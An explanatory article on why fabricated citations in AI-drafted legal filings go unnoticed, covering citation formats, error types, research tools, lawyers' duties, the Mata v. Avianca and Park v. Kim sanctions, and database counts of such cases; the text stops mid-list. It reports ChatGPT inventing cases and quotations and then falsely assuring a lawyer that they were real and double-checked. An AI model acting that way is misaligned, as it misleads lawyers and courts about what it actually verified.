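# Why lawyers and judges miss fabricated citations in AI-drafted legal filings

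## What is a legal citation, and what does checking one involve?

A fabricated citation refers to a court decision that does not exist, or joins the name of one case to the publication details of another. Since 2023, lawyers in many countries have filed court papers containing fabricated citations generated by AI, and some judges have repeated them in their own orders. Researchers and courts use the word "hallucination" for false AI output that reads as fact. Some also use it for invented quotations and wrong accounts of real decisions.

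Citations are very important in the United States, England, Canada and other common-law countries because judges make part of the law by deciding cases. A court's written reasons become precedent, which later courts generally follow in similar disputes and must follow when the earlier decision came from a higher court in the same system. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of this process to a chain novel, in which each writer continues from the existing chapters. A lawyer who wants a judge to dismiss a lawsuit therefore cites earlier decisions in which courts dismissed similar suits, and the judge needs to be able to find and read those decisions.

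### The parts of a citation

American lawyers mostly follow the Bluebook, a manual of citation style. Internet Cases, a blog on law and technology, reproduces a real citation in this format from a court order:

*Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 612 (2d Cir. 2024)

| Part | In this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Park v. Kim* | The parties |
| Volume | 91 | The volume of the series that prints the decision |
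| Reporter | F.4th | The series: the Federal Reporter, fourth series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts |
| First page | 610 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 612 | The exact page on which the lawyer relies |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which sits in New York |
| Year | 2024 | When the court decided the case |

On page 612, the court discusses the conduct of Park's lawyer. According to the passage in Language Log's *The non-culpability of ChatGPT in legal cases*, the lawyer's brief had cited a non-existent case, and she admitted that ChatGPT had generated it.

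Volume, reporter and first page are enough to find the decision. The name, court and year repeat information printed there, which helps a checker because all the parts have to agree. Decisions that don't appear in a printed reporter usually get a database number, such as "2019 WL 1396975" for a document on Westlaw, a commercial research service. Even lawyers can misread these abbreviations. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fabricated citations famous, testified that he thought "F.3d", the Federal Reporter's third series, meant "federal district, third department".

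### Why a language model can write one with no case behind it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates text piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns in the model's training data. That data contains many citations, all in the same format: two names around a "v.", a number, an abbreviation, another number, a court and a year. Such a regular format is easy to learn, but it can't be used to work out whether volume 91 really has a decision starting on page 610, because that is a separate fact for every case.

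Magesh and colleagues compare a language model answering from its training data to a student taking a closed-book exam. Their example is a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the decision against school segregation. The training data covers a case that famous, but it may hold little or nothing about an obscure one, and the model can still produce a realistic-sounding year. It can also make up a party's name or a page number, so a lawyer who asks for authority on a narrow point can get a complete, well-formed citation to a case that doesn't exist.

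In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a collection of documents, then gives the model the results along with the user's question, so that the model can base its answer on them. Magesh and colleagues found false statements in a substantial share of answers from legal research tools that use RAG, even though sellers of such tools have promoted it as the remedy for hallucination.

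### Five kinds of error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, sorts the errors in actual court filings into five types. Some types take much more work to find than others.

The simplest kind of fabricated citation is to a case that does not exist. In a Nevada lawsuit, a self-represented litigant (a person who conducts a case without a lawyer, "pro se" in American usage) cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision. Searching for such a case by volume and page, or by name, returns nothing, but a search can also return nothing because the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021, and the free database CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, mostly because they were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Confirming that a case does not exist therefore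 requires searching other sources, which can take a long time.

Looking up a citation's number can lead to a real case even when the case name is wrong. A plaintiff's attorney in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.", supposedly a Pennsylvania appeal decision, under the number 2019 WL 1396975. That number leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a case from a federal trial court in New York. Someone who only confirms that the number leads to a case will miss the error, so the checker has to open the document and compare the name, court and date. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and its rival Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case that has the same citation.

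A wrong pincite sends the reader to the wrong page of the cited decision. Liu and colleagues found one in a human-written brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, which cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68. To catch this error, a checker needs a copy that shows the printed page breaks. Free copies often lack them, which helps explain why the software in the study did worst on pincites. Without a correct pincite, later readers have to search the whole decision for the supporting passage. An Ohio federal court warned a lawyer in 2024 that it would disregard citations without pincites.

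An altered or invented quotation attributes words to a decision that does not contain them. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff's motion quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* as saying that courts have "inherent power to police themselves" and to punish people who litigate in bad faith. The quoted sentence is not in *Chambers*. A checker who has the full text can find this out by searching it, but knowing the law helps little. For their test set, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words of genuine quotations with near-synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". These changes preserve the legal point, so they give a knowledgeable reader no reason to suspect the quotation.

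The last type is a misstated authority, a real decision that a lawyer cites for something it does not say or hold. A defence lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* wrote that a Pennsylvania court, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is real, but it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words. To confirm a misstatement like this, someone has to read the whole decision, since any part of it could support the claim, and judge whether a generous reading would do so. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the misstatements in the Princeton test set, the two reviewers agreed on 95% of them and called the rest borderline.

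Other institutions divide the errors differently. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court opinions under four headings: a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real citation, a fictional quotation and a fictional holding. None of them covers wrong pincites. Counts of "hallucinations" from different sources are therefore hard to compare unless each source defines the term.

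Lawyers made these errors before language models existed, though in different proportions. *Persuasion Through Candor*, a 2019 article on appellate practice, criticized the "alarming frequency" with which lawyers misstated holdings, quoted dissenting opinions without saying so, and replaced key words with ellipses. Invented citations seem to have been rare, according to Liu and colleagues, who point to a 2009 order from the federal court in Puerto Rico, *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, that discusses one. This is a plausible impression, but they give no count for the years before language models.

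Typing mistakes were not rare. The Princeton software found more than ten in the briefs of 2012 to 2021, including "624 F.3d" for "642 F.3d". A citation with such a mistake fails a lookup, as a fabricated one does, but a search by name then finds the real case. Two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, a case before the federal appeals court for the western states, tried to excuse non-existent cases and fabricated quotations as typos, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, and the court suspended them.

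### The tools, and who can pay for them

In a full check, which lawyers call a cite-check, someone looks up every authority in a draft to confirm that it exists, that the draft quotes it correctly and that it supports the point it is cited for. Most American lawyers who do this use one of two subscription services, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw or LexisNexis's Lexis. Each provides the text and page numbers of decisions and a citator, an index that lists the later decisions citing a case and shows whether any of them has overturned it. Westlaw's citator is KeyCite and Lexis's is Shepard's.

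A citator can show that a real, accurately quoted decision is no longer law, a problem outside the five types. In 2022, the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, an earlier abortion ruling, but Magesh and colleagues show an AI tool from LexisNexis still answering a question with *Casey*'s standard. Citators do not always agree. In June 2026, UNC Law Library found 289 decisions citing *Mata v. Avianca* on Shepard's and 265 on KeyCite.

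The databases have also had to adapt to fake cases. When the judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented opinions to his sanctions order, both services at first loaded its text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss fabricated authorities and try not to link the fake citations.

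CourtListener, maintained by the non-profit Free Law Project, is free, but its coverage is incomplete and it does not show whether a decision is still good law. PACER, the federal courts' own filing system, charges by the page, and commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 for a single query, according to a law library's guide that Liu and colleagues cite. Most self-represented litigants have no subscription. In Canada, the free national database CanLII holds judgments from all the country's courts, and its coverage is generally complete after 2001. Ontario's human rights tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that American courts cannot reasonably assume that checking is so easy.

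Cost explains why lawyers skip a complete cite-check, but it is a weaker explanation for filing a case that does not exist. CourtListener, a free site, had about nine in ten of the citations in the Princeton briefs. The briefs came from federal appeals, where coverage may be better than elsewhere, but a lawyer who ran every citation through the site would at least have had a short list of citations it couldn't find to look into. Cost matters more for checking page numbers, unpublished decisions and whether a precedent still stands.

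### Who handles a filing, and what each of them owes

Someone, often a junior lawyer, drafts a brief, and a lawyer responsible for the case signs it. Co-counsel (other lawyers on the same side) may review it or argue from it. The opponent's lawyers read it to prepare their answer. A law clerk, who assists the judge, reviews the filings and verifies the arguments before the judge decides. Any of these people could look up a citation, and two sets of rules govern who must.

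Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. State courts have their own versions, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* is nearly identical. Courts can sanction the lawyer, the firm or the party. An opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper, according to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*.

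The duty of candour comes from lawyers' ethics rules. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* follows a national model. It prohibits a lawyer from "knowingly" making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or failing to correct a material false statement the lawyer made earlier. The lawyer must also disclose decisions from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows to be directly against the client, if the opponent has not. ABA's *Candor in Context* (2016) explains that the model rule prohibited only material false statements until 2002; it now covers any knowingly false statement of law.

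Unlike Rule 11, the duty of candour covers only what a lawyer does knowingly. A lawyer who pastes in a citation without looking it up does not know that it is false, and so might not breach that duty on the day of filing. Rule 11 still applies, because the lawyer made no reasonable inquiry. Candour becomes an issue once the lawyer learns that the case cannot be found and keeps quiet or defends it.

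Courts expect the lawyer who signs a filing, at a minimum, to read the authorities it cites. In a passage quoted by Internet Cases, the *Park v. Kim* court held that lawyers must do so to "confirm the existence and validity" of those authorities. It added that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'", which means Rule 11 does not allow a lawyer to rely on one. LawNext's *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025) reports that a Canadian judge also said lawyers must read cases before submitting them. According to Steptoe, the court in *LNU v. Blanche* said that a competent lawyer who has confirmed that the citations are real "must also read and reason".

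Under Rule 11, a drafter who does not sign or present the paper certifies nothing, and the signer cannot delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry. Co-counsel can take on that duty without signing, because the rule counts "later advocating" a paper as presenting it. A lawyer who argues from a colleague's brief at a hearing therefore vouches for the law in it. The U.S. Supreme Court held, under an earlier version of the rule, that a represented client who signs a paper also personally owes a reasonable inquiry.

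Neither rule requires the opponent to check the other side's citations, though the opponent has a motive to do so and sometimes finds fabrications. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Ave.*, in which opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations and alerted the court. Both rules bind the people who put papers before a court, so they don't apply to clerks and judges reading a brief. Liu and colleagues list half a dozen cases to support the view that opponents, clerks and judges are badly placed to check citations. The drafter knows whether a citation came from a decision they had in front of them or from a chatbot, but later readers see only a correctly formatted reference.

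## What happened in Mata v. Avianca?

On 27 August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee during an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued the airline in a New York state court the following July. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, which automatically halted lawsuits against it, so the two sides later agreed to drop the suit. Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022, and Avianca moved it to the federal court in Manhattan. In January 2023, Avianca asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue, and Mata had filed the new suit nearly two and a half years after the flight.

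Mata's lawyers could answer that New York's three-year limit applied instead of the treaty's two-year limit, or that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled" (paused) the two-year limit while the bankruptcy lasted. The bankruptcy argument depended on a narrow question of federal law, and the lawyers needed earlier decisions to support it.

### The brief of 1 March

Steven Schwartz had run the case from the start. He had practised for about 30 years at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, a small New York firm that mostly handles injury and workers' compensation claims in state courts. He could not appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record and signed the papers, while Schwartz continued to do the research and writing (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*).

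The firm had no Westlaw or Lexis subscription. According to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that lawyers for Schwartz and the firm later filed against sanctions, the firm used Fastcase, a cheaper research service, and a billing error had cut off its access to the federal database. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had tolled the time limit, and got general statements without any cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up", as Castel put it. In every research prompt that the judge quotes, Schwartz asked for support for Mata's side, never whether the argument was correct.

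The resulting ten-page filing, *Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023), relied mainly on an invented case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", for the bankruptcy point. It presented the case as a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta and included a quotation, most of a page long, in which the court accepted exactly what Mata needed. It cited several more invented cases to support the rest of the argument.

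Checking the citations would have taken Schwartz a few minutes. He testified that he knew of free websites where he could look up a published decision by its citation. He had even searched for the full text of "Varghese" without finding it, though his testimony left unclear whether he did so before the March brief or only before a later filing in April. Another warning sign was that the chatbot gave him only "brief excerpts" when he asked for the opinions themselves. He assumed the program had picked out the relevant passages.

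LoDuca could have made an even easier check by asking Schwartz where the cases came from, but he didn't ask, and he read none of them. He testified that he looked over the draft for "flow" and large grammatical errors, trusting a colleague of more than 25 years. He then signed it under penalty of perjury. Even a reading for style might have raised questions. The client is "Roberta" on the first page of the filing and "Roberto" on the second, and the summaries of "Shaboon v. Egyptair" and "Peterson v. Iran Air" are almost word for word the same, with Illinois changed to Washington. LoDuca also knew another way to look up cases, since he had used the Bronx County law library in the years before Fastcase, according to live notes of the later hearing by Inner City Press.

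### The warning and the court's orders

Avianca's lawyers filed a five-page reply on 15 March. They wrote that they could not locate most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. They listed seven by name. They reported finding no case called "Varghese" by name or citation, "nor any case bearing any resemblance to it". Willison (2023) reproduces the passage in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, a programmer's reconstruction of events from the court file.

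LoDuca's next check would have been to read those five pages, but he forwarded them to Schwartz unread. Schwartz did read them, and he later testified that he explained the problem away by thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." The first guess could not have been right for "Varghese", because a case with a Federal Reporter citation is by definition published. If the lawyers had withdrawn the brief at this point, they would have lost an argument and faced some embarrassment, but they never withdrew it.

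Castel's court searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions or have the lawsuit dismissed. Schwartz understood from this that the court had looked and found nothing. LoDuca asked for another week, writing that he was on vacation. It was Schwartz who was on vacation, and Castel found that the lie had helped to conceal that Schwartz was doing the work.

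Schwartz could now have gone to a bar association's library or to a colleague with a Westlaw account. In his sworn declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces at length, he said this did not occur to him. He got two of the nine decisions from Fastcase, could not find one called "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", and went back to ChatGPT for the other six. It generated partial "opinions", which he attached to an affidavit for LoDuca to sign. Schwartz testified that he carried the affidavit twenty feet to LoDuca's office, where LoDuca "looked it over, and he signed it". The affidavit, filed on 25 April, described the texts as what an unnamed "online database" made available. Willison noticed that a button from ChatGPT's screen was visible in five of the exhibits.

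Avianca's lawyers checked the new material in one day. They searched Westlaw for the two supposed federal appeals decisions, "Varghese" and "Miller v. United Airlines", and found neither. They then entered the docket numbers (the courts' file numbers) printed on the opinions into PACER and got different cases. Castel also checked with the clerk of the Atlanta appeals court, who confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires a lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Schwartz did not admit until 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT.

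### Asking ChatGPT whether its cases were real

With that admission, Schwartz submitted screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and Lexis, and in one reply it claimed to have double-checked. Willison pointed out that it could not have done so, and that a reassuring answer is a common continuation of a question like "are you sure?". Because ChatGPT had supplied the citations in the first place, its reassurances added no evidence that the cases were real.

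Schwartz changed his account of when he questioned ChatGPT about the cases. His affidavit of 25 May presented the screenshots as proof that the chatbot had assured him of its reliability, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In his declaration of 6 June, he said that he asked only after the May order, when he already suspected that "Varghese" was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change as evidence of bad faith. He also saw bad faith in Schwartz's statement that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, because Schwartz admitted at the hearing that he had done no other research. Castel did not believe Schwartz's claim that he had misunderstood "F.3d" either, because Schwartz correctly identified the abbreviation moments later.

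In late May, Willison tried to make ChatGPT write out "Varghese" in full and often got a warning or a refusal. He wondered whether Schwartz had deliberately manufactured the opinions to cover an innocent first mistake. The chat history that Schwartz filed in June weakens this theory. According to Maulsby and colleagues, Schwartz asked to see the case, and ChatGPT's reply began "Certainly!", followed by an excerpt. Castel did not find that Schwartz had set out to forge anything.

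### Signs of falsity in the opinions

The six texts looked right at a glance because they had case captions, docket numbers and the names of real judges. Castel accepted that some of their traits were "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions". Their content was less convincing. "Varghese" begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board an overbooked flight in Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but the text later places him in another kind without explanation. It stops without a conclusion.

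"Varghese" also cites other decisions, six of which do not exist as cited. Several others are real but irrelevant to the point they are cited for. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, concerns Rule 11 sanctions against a lawyer for misconduct.

In "Miller", the court applies a treaty on international flights to the real 1991 crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also mentions a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy, but Castel could find no public record of one. One of the airline's lawyers has the same name as a former US Attorney General. In "Petersen v. Iran Air" (spelled "Peterson" in the brief), the supposed court confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites its own decision as precedent.

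Some of these signs take legal knowledge or a database to detect, but noticing that a plaintiff's name and complaint change within one opinion takes neither. Castel wrote that LoDuca would have seen that "Varghese" was nonsensical from just its opening passages. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reported that at the hearing on 8 June, Castel read a few lines aloud and asked Schwartz, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?"

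### Bad faith, the penalty and the letters

Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, so Rule 11's 21-day chance to withdraw the filing did not apply. Because the lawyers lacked that protection, precedent required him to find bad faith, a higher standard than carelessness. Maulsby and colleagues argued that he could not, because bad faith meant actually knowing that the cases were false, and Schwartz had not known. They added that nobody would attempt such a fraud on purpose, because any lawyer would expect the other side to expose it quickly.

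Judge Castel applied the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats people as knowing that something is false if they are aware that it probably is and deliberately avoid confirming it. By 25 April, Schwartz had read Avianca's reply and the court's orders, and had failed to find either "Varghese" or "Zicherman". Castel based the finding against him on the April affidavit and the misleading explanations that followed. He wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would merely have been unreasonable, which suggests that Schwartz might have escaped sanctions if he had confessed in March.

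LoDuca's position was worse than Schwartz's in one respect, because Castel held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without any inquiry, especially as he knew how little experience Schwartz had with federal law. His sworn April affidavit and his lie about a vacation were further evidence of bad faith. But the opinion focuses mostly on what both men did after the warning. Castel wrote that if they had come clean shortly after Avianca's reply, or after his April orders, "the record now would look quite different".

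On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, who were jointly liable for it. The amount is small compared with some later sanctions. Castel said that the penalty was meant only to deter, and noted that the lawyers had clean records, sincere remorse and no financial motive. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees. He also ordered them to send his ruling and the hearing transcript, with a letter, to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) reported on 5 July that they had apologised anyway, to their client and seven judges.

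A footnote in the ruling shows how easily such citations spread. In the first version of their brief against sanctions, the defence lawyers listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities, the list of decisions at the front. They noticed the error and corrected it themselves.

### Park v. Kim

On 9 September 2023, less than three months after the *Mata* ruling, a lawyer named Jae Lee filed a reply brief in the federal appeals court that covers New York. The brief cited only two court decisions, and one of them did not exist. When the court could not find it and ordered a copy, Lee answered that she couldn't supply one. She had spent considerable time searching for a case on a point she believed uncontroversial. After finding nothing, she asked ChatGPT, which had earlier helped her find a key for antique furniture. Like Schwartz, she turned to a chatbot after an ordinary search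 had failed, when a real case was least likely to exist.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to the conduct of the plaintiff's lawyer, Lee, which it addressed separately. The judges made explicit what *Mata* had left mostly implied, that Rule 11 requires lawyers to read and confirm the authorities they cite. They could "think of no other way" to ensure that an argument has a basis in existing law. Lee had suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The judges replied that a licensed lawyer needs no special AI rule to know that her filings must be accurate. They referred her to the court's disciplinary panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary.

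### The hope that publicity would be enough

Many observers in 2023 expected the publicity about *Mata* to prevent similar filings. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the worldwide attention had "an unintended silver lining in the form of deterrence". Willison thought that people ignore warnings on a screen but respond to stories, and he hoped this one would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals. Schwartz's defenders called him and his firm "poster children" for the dangers of new technology and argued that a sanction would add nothing. Castel cited the publicity as one reason he thought these particular lawyers were unlikely to do it again.

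The hope was reasonable for anyone who blamed the fake citations on ignorance, since Schwartz swore that he had no idea a chatbot could invent a case. But there was already some evidence that the problem extended beyond one small firm. Lat (2023), in *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, relayed a report that a partner at a large firm had received memos with fake citations from at least two junior lawyers. By the day of the *Park* ruling, the law professor Eugene Volokh had seen 13 such cases in a year, according to a post quoted by Language Log. "I thought we learned our lesson the first time", a commentator for the New York State Bar Association (2024) wrote about Lee. In May 2025, when a public database listed 116 cases from 12 countries, Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called his prediction naive.

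## How many fabricated citations reach courts, and who files them?

Nobody knows how many fabricated citations reach courts. The best available figure is a count of court decisions that discuss AI hallucinations, from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. The database listed 116 cases in May 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds of the cases come from the United States, and in about 60% of those US cases the person who filed the false material had no lawyer.

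### How Charlotin's database works

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he realised while teaching that there was little data on hallucinations in legal work. Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal that discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's allegation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he calls "a judgment call on my part".

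These rules leave out fake citations that no court noticed, that a judge noticed but did not mention, or that a lawyer withdrew before the court wrote anything.

The database is also too broad for counting fabricated citations, because it includes invented quotations, misstated authorities and false exhibits. Its earliest entry, from Brazil's electoral court in April 2023, concerns a lawyer who filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT. An entry from Manchester the following month is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether any formal decision exists. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two.

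One decision can also cover many errors. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors by the company LawDistrict. About 1,900 of them (53%) were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

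Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels information. He told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so his database is not a reliable way to compare how bad the problem is in different countries. When it had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, 1,116 were American, 173 Canadian, 74 Australian and 59 British, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

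### The rise in 2025 and the decline in 2026

Charlotin's list of cases grew slowly at first and then very quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reported 129 cases, more than 30 of which Charlotin had added in May 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 690 by 16 December. The total soon reached 712, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that courts had written about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 in the version dated 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

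Some of this growth could come from Charlotin getting better at finding cases, but separate searches also found a steep rise. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reported a sevenfold increase in 2025, based on the company's own analysis of court orders. In Canada, a keyword search of public decisions found seven that flagged non-existent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Law360 Canada (2026) reported that these 111 decisions identified at least 211 non-existent cases. In 29 of the decisions, the court did not settle whether AI was the source, so some might not qualify for Charlotin's database. The Princeton study's total of more than 1,000 filings does not independently confirm the rise, because Liu and colleagues merged their own cases with Charlotin's.

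In April 2026 Charlotin still thought the rate was increasing, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Legal Reader also described the problem as accelerating, because the database had 574 American cases for the first half of 2026 and only 526 for all of 2025. By November, however, the quarterly counts showed a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, likewise reported that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters. The third-quarter count was still well above the 2025 quarterly average.

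This decline is probably smaller than it looks, because some cases are added to the database late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 250 of the older cases after that. A few were new decisions from the last two weeks of December, but he must have found many of the others late. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too, though perhaps not enough to cancel the decline, and it is too early to conclude much from the fourth-quarter figure.

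Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. He may be right, but his data can't separate the effect of better tools from changes in how often courts notice fake citations or write about them.

### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Vaquill AI downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and sorted the 1,492 American entries by who had used the AI. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The remaining entries, about 20, involved people such as expert witnesses, judges and prosecutors.

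The number of cases has grown, but the share involving self-represented litigants has hardly changed. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 308 self-represented litigants among 524 American cases in 2025 (59%) and 405 among 668 in 2026 up to 27 July (61%).

Self-represented litigants seem to appear in Charlotin's database far more often than their share of lawsuits would predict. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party was about 11% for many years and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison is rough because Charlotin's database also includes state courts and prisoners' cases, and one lawsuit can produce many filings.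 Still, the gap between 17% and the database's 59% is large, and it makes sense because most self-represented litigants have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis.

The lawyers' share is more surprising, since lawyers know they must read what they cite. By year of decision, Vaquill AI found four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi cited Charlotin's count of 239 such cases. The count more than doubled in the next eight months, although the earlier and later counts may define the group differently.

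### Which lawyers appear in the database?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked more closely at the lawyers. She downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved a lawyer or paralegal. After she removed a duplicate and two cases that concerned self-represented litigants, 114 cases remained, with orders dating from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the orders to find out which side had filed the false material and which firm was responsible, and checked the court's file when an order did not say. She took each firm's size from its website or a legal directory, but sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

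Some cases involved more than one firm, so the 114 cases produced 129 firms or government offices:

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Readers can't tell from the table whether small firms are more careless without a comparison to the profession as a whole. Pfefferkorn describes American law as dominated by small and solo practices, but she gives no figure for their share of lawyers or of court filings. The answer depends heavily on their share of filings. If practices of up to 25 lawyers produce 90% of all lawyers' court filings, they appear in the database exactly as often as expected. If they produce 60%, each of their filings is six times as likely to appear in the database as a larger firm's (90/60 divided by 10/40).

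Even a sixfold difference would not prove that lawyers in large firms rely less on invented cases, because a large firm has more people who might catch the error before filing. In 2023, a partner at a large firm reportedly received fake citations from junior lawyers. If the partner caught them in time, they would not appear in the database.

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 of the 114 cases (56%) and defence lawyers in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases that fit neither label. The makeup of the profession is less likely to explain this difference, because a typical lawsuit has both a plaintiff and a defendant filing papers. Unequal checking could still explain it, because a company defending a lawsuit may be able to pay for a closer reading of the other side's brief than an injured plaintiff can.

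The data are even less informative about which AI tools produce the most fabricated citations. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and the Lexis tools in three each. A year later, Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of 587 lawyer entries, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT or one of the GPT models behind it. ChatGPT could appear most often because more people use it, even if all the tools are equally unreliable. Specialised legal tools may instead be more reliable than general chatbots, as The Straits Times takes the database to suggest, but the database can't distinguish between the two explanations.

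### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on four things:

1. how many filings cite court decisions;
2. what share of those filings someone drafted with AI;
3. what share of the AI-assisted filings contain a fabricated citation or similar error;
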